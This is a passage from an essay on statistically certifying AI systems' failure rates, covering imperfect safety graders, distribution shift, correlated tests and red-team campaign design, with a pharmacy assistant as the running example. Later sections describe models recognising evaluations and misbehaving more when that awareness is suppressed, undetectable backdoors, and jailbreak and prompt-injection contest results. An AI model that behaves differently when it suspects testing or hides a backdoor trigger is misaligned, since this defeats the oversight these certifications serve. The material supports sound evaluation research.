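| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |

These are small samples. WildGuard's single miss in 50 supports an s of only about 91% at 95% confidence.

Some judges rarely miss failures because they flag too much. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, human annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) audited a judge of AI agents with long-term memory and found 2 misses and 112 false alarms on the answers that used memory. Such a judge is well suited to certification if people have time to review its flags.

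Subtle failures are harder to catch. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared automated judges with human reviewers on 2,869 outputs from models that read both images and text. A majority vote of the judges missed 18% of the harmful outputs when the prompt was harmful and 42% when it was benign. The 42% figure is probably the better guide for a pharmacy, where most prompts are ordinary questions.

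Judges are least accurate on outputs produced by deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for outputs that four models produced under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four common safety judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on outputs that all the others got wrong. These results probably exaggerate how bad judges are in general, because the labels cover only outputs that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. For the same reason, we can't use the study to estimate how many failures that fifth judge missed.

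A judge may also lack the information it needs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges on claims that were supposed to agree with a source text. They averaged each judge's accuracy on faulty claims with its accuracy on correct ones, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Seeing the source made more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. A grader for the pharmacy assistant should therefore see the official dosing information as well as the answer.

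Certification requires the share of real failures that the grader misses, but a published false negative rate may be calculated differently. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, which is 26 misses among all 270 responses checked. Based on the paper's other figures, there were about 195 real failures, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

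High agreement between graders is also weak evidence that they catch failures. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) had two judges score the same 250 responses, and they agreed on 95.2%. One flagged 21 responses as unsafe and the other 19. These figures imply that at least one judge flagged 26 responses, but both flagged only 14 of those. Most of their agreement was on responses that neither flagged.

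In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in advice on regulated subjects such as finance. They translated answers into five languages and checked whether six judges changed their verdicts. One judge's safety verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but because it had called nearly everything safe, its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges were more reliable on violent content.

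We know less about how often people miss failures, because most of these studies treat human labels as correct. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.9% of verdicts about whether a response broke a given rule, and a model judge agreed with the annotators on 86.7%. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) observed that human evaluators tend to trust fluent answers, skim for keywords and overlook contradictions, but it didn't measure how often they missed failures. A developer who relies on human graders should therefore test them on known failures too.

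### Combining a model grader with a few human labels

Several statistical methods use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of verdicts from a model. Suppose the grader catches a share s of failures and wrongly flags a share a of good outputs. The overall rate of flags is then f = s·p + a·(1−p), and solving for p gives

p = (f − a)/(s − a)

The Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978, estimates the true failure rate by correcting for the grader's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. If a judge flags 70% of failures, wrongly flags 10% of acceptable answers, and flags 13% of answers overall, the formula gives a true failure rate of 5%. The paper also gives a confidence interval that accounts for chance in both the test and the estimates of the judge's two error rates. In one of its examples with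 this judge, it takes about 200 human-labelled answers to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same relationship into a certification test. If a system fails at exactly the tolerated rate ε, its expected flag rate is a + (s − a)·ε. The test certifies a system only if its observed flag rate is below this value by a margin that allows for sampling error in that rate and in the estimates of s and a. In simulations with a tolerated rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the test could certify good systems more often than a test using the human labels alone, if the judge was accurate enough. The guarantee is approximate, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may be less precise when failures are rare.

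The test also needs many human-checked answers when failures are rare. Suppose s is 90%, a is 1% and the tolerated rate is 0.1%. The judge will flag 1% of a perfect assistant's answers and 1.089% of the answers of an assistant at the tolerated rate. To tell these apart, the developer needs a very precise estimate of a. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, it takes about 34,000 human-checked good answers to give a perfect assistant an even chance of passing. If people grade everything and find no failures, 2,995 answers are enough.

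*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't need separate estimates of s and a. *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula as the judge model's average verdict on a large set plus the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a small set. For example, if the judge flags 2% of 100,000 answers, and in a random 1,000 of them people find 5% failures but the judge flags only 2%, the estimate is 2% + (5% − 2%) = 5%.

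If neither the judge nor the people find any failures, the estimate is zero and the usual interval shrinks to a point, which is the mistake Langford warned about. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) extends PPI to tests that don't rely on large-sample approximations and can stop at any time. But every method needs human labels if nothing is known about s. Suppose the assistant fails slightly more than once in 1,000 cases and the judge misses every failure. The judge's verdicts will be the same as for a perfect assistant, so only the human sample can reveal the difference. Certifying 0.1% at 95% confidence therefore takes 2,995 human-checked answers, however many more the judge has graded.

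To manage with fewer, the developer needs evidence about s from known failures. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works if the human-labelled set contains a much larger share of failures than the test, as long as s and a are the same in both. PPI can become biased in that situation. The formula is therefore attractive when failures are rare, but it assumes that the grader catches real failures as often as known ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version that lets the judge's error rates vary between kinds of output, which helps with clustered misses if the developer has labels for each kind.

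### When reasonable graders disagree

All these corrections assume that each output either is or isn't a failure. That is nearly true for a rule like "never recommend more than the licensed dose", but not for "never give misleading advice about side effects", because two careful pharmacists could disagree about whether a reassuring answer is misleading.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable usually still have to choose one. They propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In their study of toxic comments, the judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for several reasonable answers. They also argue that disagreement among raters in such cases undermines PPI, which treats human labels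 as correct.

A developer can make a vague rule testable by setting a threshold, such as counting an answer as a failure if at least half of the raters object. The choice of threshold can change the result. Suppose ten pharmacists read each of the 3,000 answers, and only two answers draw objections, from three pharmacists each. With a threshold of 50%, there are no failures and the limit is 0.10%. With a threshold of 20%, there are two failures and the limit is 0.21%. The developer therefore has to set the threshold before seeing the ratings.

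Another option is to draw a pharmacist at random from a stated group for each answer and count the answer as a failure if that pharmacist objects. If there are no objections in 3,000 tests, the ordinary bound limits the probability that a random pharmacist from the group would object to a random answer. That probability has a precise meaning even when an answer has no correct label. But the draws must be independent, so three pharmacists who grade 1,000 answers each provide much weaker evidence about the group. The bound can also hide serious problems, because a dangerous answer will usually pass if only one pharmacist in 100 knows it is dangerous.

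Replacing the pharmacists with models changes what the certificate measures. *StereoTales* (2026) compared 23 model raters with people on 1,580 pairings of a social group with an attribute. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, but nearly all the model families rated stereotypes about social class and ideology as less harmful than people did. If such a panel finds no failures, the result only bounds how often those models would object, and the people affected could object much more often.

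A developer can avoid much of this disagreement by certifying a narrower rule, but that rule will cover fewer harms. For example, an assistant could always follow the rule about licensed doses and still frighten patients into stopping a medicine they need.

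## When tests differ from real use or depend on each other

Even with a perfect grader, a test with no failures is evidence of a low failure rate only on cases like those in the test. Suppose the pharmacy drew its 3,000 test prompts from a summer's messages, and 10% of the prompts were about children's medicines. In winter, that share rises to 30%. If all the assistant's failures involve children's medicines, its failure rate in winter will be three times the summer rate.

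To correct for a known mismatch, let P(x) be the share of case x in testing, Q(x) its share in use, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on it. If no case is more than W times as common in use as in testing, then Q(x) ≤ W·P(x) for every x, and

failure rate in use = Σ Q(x)·f(x) ≤ W·Σ P(x)·f(x) = W·p

where p is the failure rate on the test distribution. In the example W is 3, so the pharmacy's limit of 0.1% becomes 0.3% in winter. Certifying 0.1% for winter from summer prompts takes 8,986 clean tests instead of 2,995.

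We can get the same answer by discarding some of the tests. If the developer keeps all 300 prompts about children and a random 700 of the other 2,700, the remaining 1,000 prompts have the winter mix. With no failures, they support a limit of 0.3%. Drawing prompts in the winter proportions from the start would take fewer tests.

The calculation assumes that winter questions about children resemble summer ones. If questions about infant cough syrup rise from one prompt in 1,000 to one in 50, W is 20 and the limit is 2%. Nobody can list every kind of free-text prompt, so people testing a chat assistant usually assume W rather than measure it.

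Real use may include cases that testing could never have produced, such as questions about a medicine launched in the autumn. W is then infinite, and the bound no longer limits the failure rate. The developer can still get a usable bound by counting every such case as a failure. If these cases make up at most a share q of use, the failure rate in use is at most W·p + q. With q at 2%, the pharmacy's winter limit would be 2.3%, almost all of it from the new medicine.

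Ladkin and Littlewood describe how some industrial programs stop doing their normal job when a special combination of inputs switches them into maintenance mode. The supplier's operating records leave this mode out. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the program will fail, even though the customer's other inputs match the records. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the two input distributions must be identical, not just similar. The formula with q is less strict, but it requires a limit on how often the unseen input occurs, and this customer doesn't know that the input exists.

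Self-driving cars have the same problem with road conditions. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to estimating a single accident rate per mile, because driving safely on a quiet motorway is weak evidence of safety in city rain. He gives each driving condition its own accident rate and also treats the mix of conditions as uncertain. In some of his constructed examples, the predicted accident rate rises after a test with no accidents. This could happen, for example, if the test shows that hard miles are more common than expected. If we expect one accident per million easy miles and 20 per million hard ones, raising the share of hard miles from 10% to 30% raises the overall prediction from 2.9 to 6.7 per million. The absence of accidents on a short drive would lower that prediction only slightly.

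### When only the average mismatch is known

A developer who cannot name a largest ratio W may still be willing to assume that use and testing are close on average. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, worked out how many examples a learner needs under this weaker assumption. Their learner must reach an error rate of at most ε on every distribution within a fixed distance of the one that supplied its examples. The distance depends on the average of (Q/P)^k for a chosen power k above 1, so a larger k penalises big ratios more heavily.

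In the realizable case, where some member of the class makes no errors, the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε^(k/(k−1)) instead of 1/ε. This is 1/ε² for k = 2 and gets closer to 1/ε as k increases. Ordinary training that minimises errors on the sample comes close to these rates, so the developer needs more data but not a new method.

An example with one fixed system shows where the square comes from. Suppose the developer knows only that the ratio Q/P has a variance of at most 1. A kind of prompt that makes up one in a million test prompts could make up almost one in 1,000 prompts in use. If the assistant fails on exactly these prompts, its failure rate in use is about 0.1%, but 3,000 tests would almost certainly include none of them. To certify 0.1% in use, the developer has to show that the failure rate in testing is below about one in a million, which takes around three million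 tests without a failure.

Like W, these distances cover only changes in how common existing kinds of case are. If a case has probability zero in testing, it has probability zero in every distribution that Aigner-Horev and colleagues consider. Their theorem therefore gives no guarantee for cases involving the new medicine.

### Prompts that fail together

A test set can have the right mix of prompts and still contain far less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose the developer's 3,000 prompts come from 100 templates, such as "Can I take [medicine] with alcohol?", with 30 versions of each. If failure depends only on the template, all 30 versions pass or fail together. The 3,000 prompts then provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests, and the 95% bound is 2.95% instead of 0.1%.

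The limit of 2.95% remains valid even if failure depends only partly on the template. If the developer drew the templates independently and in the proportions found in use, the first prompts from each template form a sample of 100 independent cases. Finding no failures in those 100 is enough to support the limit, however the other 2,900 prompts are related.

The other versions do help if they can fail separately. Suppose some templates are weak, and the assistant fails on 10% of the versions of a weak template but never on versions of other templates. Testing thirty versions will expose a weak template about 96% of the time. A clean record then limits the share of weak templates to 3.1% and the failure rate to 0.31%. But the developer can use this figure only if they know the 10% rate, which they can't learn from a record with no failures.

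Consecutive tests can also be related. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons. A failure can corrupt a program's stored data and make the next failure more likely. Bad weather puts an aircraft's control software under stress for many minutes, and an autonomous vehicle can make a series of mistakes when driving conditions suddenly change.

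An earlier paper by the same researchers has a formula for this. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers, the failure rate p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of n passes in a row is

(1−p)·(1 − (1−λ)·p/(1−p))^(n−1)

If λ equals p, a failure has no effect on the next test, and the chance of passing all n tests is (1−p)^n. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. A system that fails on 0.1% of cases then has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests, compared with 5% if the tests are independent. Ruling out that failure rate at 95% confidence would take about 29,900 tests without a failure, ten times as many as with independent tests.

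In the extreme case where λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, and the formula reduces to 1−p for any n. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so tests after the first would provide no further evidence.

### Why more passes can lower confidence

An assessor rarely knows λ. Salako and Zhao use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states how likely correlation is and the analysis uses the beliefs least favourable to the system that are consistent with that statement. They applied it to a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, the figure for a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The assessors in their example gave a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests. At first, failure-free tests raised the assessors' confidence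 almost as much as independent tests would have. After more failure-free tests, their confidence peaked and then fell towards zero.

This sounds like a mistake, but a simplified example shows why it happens. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities:

- The system is good, failing once in 100,000 cases, and the tests are independent (75%).
- The system is bad, failing once in 1,000, and the tests are independent (20%).
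- The system is bad, and all the tests pass or fail together (5%).

A second assessor has no doubts about independence and gives the first two possibilities 75% and 25%. Their beliefs change as follows:

| Tests passed without a failure | Probability of a good system, no doubts | Probability of a good system, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
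| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% |

The first 10,000 passes nearly rule out the possibility that the system is bad and the tests are independent. But even the good system should fail about ten times in a million cases, so a million passes in a row would be very surprising. The only possibility that easily explains so many passes is that the tests could never reveal failures. Salako and Zhao mention that this could happen in practice if the test cases are too easy or the grader doesn't notice failures.

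The fall in confidence happens whenever the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation. Doubts about negative correlation, where a failure makes the next test more likely to pass, made no visible difference. The result also depends on assuming that every system has some chance of failing. Preliminary results suggest that confidence falls much less if the assessor thinks the software might be free of faults, which makes sense because a faultless system would also explain a million passes. Salako and Zhao (2023) report that a record with a few failures can sometimes support more confidence than a clean one, probably because isolated failures are evidence that the tests can detect failures and that failures don't come in runs.

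### The dispute over software failure rates

Software engineers disagree about whether programs have failure rates. Daniels and Tudor argue that the model of repeated independent trials is "fundamentally flawed" for most software. They reason that physical parts wear out at random, but a program with a fault will fail every time the circumstances that trigger it recur.

In one of their examples, a program adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter returns to zero after 65,535, which makes the program give a wrong output, so the program runs correctly 65,535 times and then fails. In another, a program that can't handle 29 February starts on 1 March 2016. It runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. They add that defects cluster. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had no known defects, so finding one defect in a component suggests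 that there are more nearby.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these are examples of bad modelling. A trial needs a defined starting state, an input and an outcome. In the counter example, each run starts with a different number in memory, so the runs aren't repetitions of the same trial. Resetting the program's memory before every run fixes this. In the leap-day example, the date is an input, and every future date lies outside the range of dates already tested, so W in the correction for a mismatch is infinite.

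Ladkin and Littlewood had already explained how a program that always gives the same output for the same input can fail at random. Nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive, so the failures are as random as the inputs. In an email discussion years before his paper with Daniels, Nick Tudor agreed that the environment is almost certainly random but said that the software isn't, and so has no reliability of its own. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, suggested speaking of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair".

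Ladkin and Littlewood seem right on the principle. Even Daniels and Tudor accept the model for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, cite a more important case, the main software-based protection system at Sizewell B. Engineers used statistical testing to show with high confidence that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Demands on such a system may come a year apart, so one plausibly has no effect on the next. Littlewood and Strigini also note that Daniels and Tudor's preferred evidence, nearly 30 years of safe flying with software developed to an aviation standard, is itself a statistical argument.

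Defect clustering also weakens the evidence from failure-free tests less than Daniels and Tudor suggest. If the test inputs are independent draws, the probability of a clean record depends only on the total share of inputs that fail, wherever the faults are in the code. Clustering matters more when successive inputs stay in the same faulty region for a while, as in Salako and Zhao's model.

Daniels and Tudor are right, however, that the conditions often fail in ways that a clean record can't reveal. In one of Ladkin and Littlewood's own examples, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals, but it stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. In another, a customer has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. Ladkin and Littlewood count everything between switching the computer on and switching it off as one input, so those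 hours contain far fewer than 100 million trials. They also doubt that anyone could show that future use will have the same distribution of inputs.

The two sides also disagree about running time. Daniels and Tudor say that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no evidence about whether it can run for two hours. Ladkin sees almost no difference between a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies. Both claims can be true. It doesn't matter which copy runs a trial if the program resets after every trial. But if the program keeps running and slowly fills its memory, one-hour tests don't cover the conditions it meets in the second hour.

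The leap-day example also shows that a correct limit on the failure rate isn't always a useful prediction. After 1,460 days without a failure, the usual formula gives an upper limit of 0.21% per day. That limit is correct for the long-run average, because the program fails on one day in 1,461, or 0.07%. But every copy of the program will fail on the same day, and the date is predictable. Littlewood and Strigini recommend testing on a proper sample of the dates on which the system will run. With a simulated clock and randomly chosen dates, 4,376 tests would have a 95% chance of finding the fault, though a tester who thinks of leap years could find it with one.

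For the pharmacy assistant, a sensible trial is a complete conversation that starts with no stored history. Later messages in a conversation depend on earlier ones, but separate conversations can be independent. If the assistant keeps notes about each customer, the starting state changes from one conversation to the next, as in the counter example. The developer would then have to start each test conversation with notes drawn at random from those found in real use, or treat each customer's whole history as one trial.

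### Systems that can recognise a test

A program with a leap-day fault behaves differently on one date by accident, but an AI system can also behave differently because something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5. This means it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Both were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chat.

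Recognising a test does not invalidate the certificate if the system behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) gives some evidence that behaviour can change. In about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. The 13% includes only suspicions the model wrote down, so the model could have recognised other tests too. Newer models may well be better at recognising tests, so these 2025 results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

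To see the effect on the bound, suppose a system recognises a share r of tests and never fails on those. On the rest, it fails at the same rate u as in real use. Its failure rate in testing is (1−r)·u, so a clean record gives

u ≤ ln(1/δ)/((1−r)·n)

This has the same form as the bound for a grader that misses a share r of failures. If the pharmacy assistant recognises 90% of tests, the limit after 3,000 clean tests is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises 99%, the limit is 10%. If it recognises every test, it passes all n of them, however large n is and however often it fails in use. A safe system would produce the same record, so no statistical method could distinguish the two.

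More tests help only if the developer has an upper limit on r that is below 100%. A study of whether models can correctly label transcripts as tests or real use doesn't provide one, because a model could react to signs of a test without being able to name them, or name them without reacting.

The most direct solution is to make the tests part of real use. The pharmacy could send real customer messages to the assistant, have staff answer the customers, and grade the assistant's unused answers. If the assistant's input is the same in testing as in real use, it cannot recognise the test. This is harder for an assistant that places orders or has long conversations, because its actions affect what happens next, and a simulated pharmacy may contain details that reveal the test.

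### Backdoors that testing can't find

Someone can also deliberately make a system behave differently in use than in testing. A *backdoor* is a hidden change that makes a system misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing cannot find some backdoors.

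The construction uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message in a way that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. The modified system gives the output the attacker wants if its input contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. The attacker can add a signature to almost any input by changing it slightly. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two systems differ, which would take more computing than is practical.

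This version hides the backdoor from someone who can only run the system. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain training methods, even someone who can inspect the finished model's parameters can't efficiently tell whether it has a backdoor. Their results are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and don't show that any particular language model has such a backdoor.

A certificate that the failure rate is below 0.1% can still be correct for ordinary customers' prompts when the model has a backdoor of this kind, because customers will practically never type a valid signature by chance. But the failure rate can be close to 100% on inputs from the person with the key. Testers who suspect such a backdoor can't produce the input that would reveal it, whereas they can check for a suspected calendar fault by setting the clock to 29 February. The developer needs other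 evidence, for example that it controlled who trained the model and how.

### Changes after testing

A new model version, system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) or tool creates a new system, which the old certificate doesn't cover. Daniels and Tudor apply the same rule to hardware changes. If the developer rents the model from another company, that company could replace it without the pharmacy changing anything, so the developer should lock the version in the contract or the settings.

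Old test results can still support a claim about a new version of the system if the developer can put an upper limit on how often its behavior differs. If the new version behaves differently in at most a fraction c of cases, its failure rate is at most the old rate plus c. Suppose the pharmacy adds a tool that checks whether a medicine is in stock. A separate program sends 4% of conversations to a version of the assistant with the tool and leaves the other 96% exactly as before. Without further tests, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 4.1%.

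The developer can do much better by testing only the part that changed. If 500 independent conversations with the tool produce no failures, the failure rate in such conversations is at most 0.74% at 97.5% confidence. They make up 4% of use, so they add at most 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The original 3,000 tests give a limit of 0.12% at the same confidence. Adding the two gives an overall limit of about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

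This works only because the separate program guarantees that most conversations stay the same. Developers often add a tool by describing it in the system prompt, which changes the model's input in every conversation. Even one new sentence there could affect an answer about an unrelated medicine. The developer then has no useful limit on c and needs another 2,995 tests without a failure to certify the same failure rate of 0.1%.

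## What a red-team campaign that finds nothing can certify

Random customer messages are poor evidence about deliberate attacks, because few customers try to trick the pharmacy assistant into recommending an overdose. The developer can hire red-teamers to try. Suppose they make 3,000 attempts and every one fails. It is hard to say what the rule of three's usual limit of 0.1% would apply to.

A red-team campaign that finds no failures doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, because its attempts weren't drawn from the distribution of ordinary use. An assistant that leaves out a necessary drug interaction warning in 2% of its answers could still resist every attempt to get it to recommend an overdose. The developer can't treat the attempts as covering ordinary questions on the grounds that they were harder, because they were harder in only one respect and most ordinary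 questions were never tested.

The attempts weren't independent either. A red-teamer who gets a refusal changes the next prompt in response, so 3,000 attempts may be variations on a few ideas. Part of the calculation still holds. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, given its prompt and everything that happened before it. A version of the usual argument shows that a campaign has at most a 5% chance of making attempts whose values of q add up to 3 or more without any succeeding. So if all 3,000 attempts fail, their average q is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence.

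But this limit applies only to the attempts the team made, and a team with no good ideas gets the same limit as a team of experts. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same prompt, every q is either zero or one, and the limit adds nothing to the fact that the attempts failed.

### When one success is enough

The developer usually wants to know whether any input can break the assistant, but they can't learn that from a bound on the average failure rate. Suppose one message in 2,000 comes from someone trying to break the assistant, and every attempt succeeds. If no other messages cause failures, the failure rate in use is 0.05%, which is below a certified bound of 0.1%.

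A low success rate per attempt also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and more than 99.99% in 10,000. An attacker who succeeds once can reuse or publish the prompt, and the success rate may then be close to 100%.

Attackers who learn as they go can succeed much more often than attackers who make independent attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Ten attempts picked at random would include a success at most about 30% of the time. Yet the measured success rate with ten queries was close to 100% for most of the models, so those queries were far more effective than typical attempts.

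The success rate in a red-team contest depends on what the organisers count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a competition in which 464 people held 271,588 chats with AI agents, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of chats and 12.8% of submissions. Participants could practise as much as they liked before submitting, so both percentages depend on their habits as well as on the models.

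Defences that stop nearly every attack in a fixed set have often done worse against attackers who adapt, as *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found for two recent models. A certificate about attacks must therefore either exclude adaptive attacks from its claim or be based on tests that each allow the attacker to adapt.

### Sampling from a fixed attack distribution

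In one design, the tester specifies an attack distribution, which is a random process that generates adversarial inputs, then draws independent inputs from it and counts failures. The ordinary bound then applies to p, the probability that an input drawn from this process makes the system fail. *Lumos* (2025) lets testers write such a process as a short program, which draws the samples and passes the results to the Clopper–Pearson method.

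Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied this design to whole conversations. They used 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime, each built around one harmful request. For each scenario, they used language models to write related but less harmful questions, kept 100, and linked pairs that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. A conversation is a random sequence of five questions from this network, and it counts as a failure if a judge model, GPT-4o, labels any answer catastrophic.

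They used four ways of drawing the sequence:

- *Random questions.* The process picks questions without regard to the links and sometimes adds a known adversarial text.
- *Linked path.* Each question is a neighbour of the one before.
- *Path with a set ending.* The last question must also be close to the harmful request.
- *Reactive path.* The choice of the next question depends partly on whether the model refused the last one.

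The reactive path adapts within a conversation, but this doesn't weaken the bound, because each whole conversation is one test.

Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each scenario and each way of drawing, and computed a 95% interval for the failure rate. The table gives the median interval across scenarios, for whichever of the four distributions gave the highest limits:

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
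|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but they show what the design can do. Its lower limits are more useful than its upper ones. Anyone who can run the same sampling process against DeepSeek-R1 should expect to succeed in most cybercrime conversations, at least in the median scenario, and a better attacker would do at least as well.

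The upper limits are much weaker. With no failures in 50 conversations, the two-sided interval reaches 7.1% and a one-sided 95% limit is 5.8%, even for a perfect model. Each model has 272 intervals, one for each combination of scenario and distribution. A Bonferroni correction, which would give 95% confidence that all 272 upper limits hold at once, would raise the limit for zero failures in 50 to about 16%.

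An upper limit also doesn't cover an attacker who uses a different process. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the median interval was 2.8–20.5% with random questions and 19.5–46.7% with the reactive path. A developer who had tested only random questions would have certified a limit that probably fails under a modest change to the process. For DeepSeek-R1, random questions were instead the most successful, so a developer can't just pick the distribution that works best on other models.

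A certificate also applies only to the conversation length tested, so one for five-question conversations doesn't cover nine-question ones. In one scenario that Wang and colleagues examined more closely, longer conversations generally produced higher failure rates for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude.

In this design, the grader's false alarms can push a lower limit above the true failure rate and make a model look proven unsafe when it isn't, though they can't weaken a bound from a clean record.

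Sampling conversations revealed much more than asking the same questions separately. The lower limit was more than five percentage points above the success rate of single questions in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime scenario and distribution for DeepSeek-R1, and in 95 for Claude Sonnet 4. Wang and colleagues call the comparison rough because it compares a rate per question with a rate per conversation.

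Developers can use the same design to test a filter instead of a whole system. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the share of attacks that a filter misses, assuming that the malicious examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If a filter caught all 300 attacks in such a sample, its miss rate would be at most 1% at 95% confidence. The bound would stop applying once attackers learned how the filter reacts and changed their attacks.

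### Treating each red-teamer as one test

The other design lets red-teamers search however they like and counts each person's entire campaign as one test. The system fails if that person breaks it within an agreed number of hours. Each campaign gives a single yes-or-no result, no matter how the person adapts during it.

Suppose the developer draws 50 people at random from a stated population, such as the members of a bug-bounty platform. Each works alone for 40 hours, and none succeeds. By the formula for one fixed system, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 5.8% of that population would succeed under the same terms. The terms include the hours, the pay, the tools, and how much the red-teamers learn about the results of each attempt.

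Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 people working for 40 hours each. That is 11,960 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. The developer could instead divide the original 2,000 hours among 2,000 people, and the limit would fall to 0.15%. But that limit would apply only to attacks people can complete in an hour. If the system takes at least two days to break, everyone given an hour will fail, no matter how many people the developer recruits.

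The testers must also work independently. If 50 people share ideas in groups of five, the developer has only ten independent groups, and the upper limit on the share of such groups that would succeed is 26%. Independence is hard to ensure in public contests because participants can talk to each other or read about someone else's success online.

Random selection is probably the least realistic assumption. Volunteers differ from the population they come from, and developers have no list of attackers to sample from. A developer who recruits experts can argue that ordinary users would do no better, but that is a judgement about people that doesn't follow from the bound. The argument also wouldn't cover a well-funded criminal group.

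Even if every assumption holds, the limit describes an average over people. A limit of 5.8% allows 58 successful attackers in a population of 1,000, and any one of them could publish the method. To show at 95% confidence that nobody in the 1,000 would succeed, the developer would have to test 950 of them, because a random sample of that size would miss a single successful attacker 5% of the time.

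A program that searches adaptively can replace a person. The developer can run it thousands of times, with fresh random choices and a fixed budget each time, and count each run as one test. This amounts to sampling from an attack distribution, with the whole search as the random process. It makes low limits practical to establish, but they apply only to that program.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

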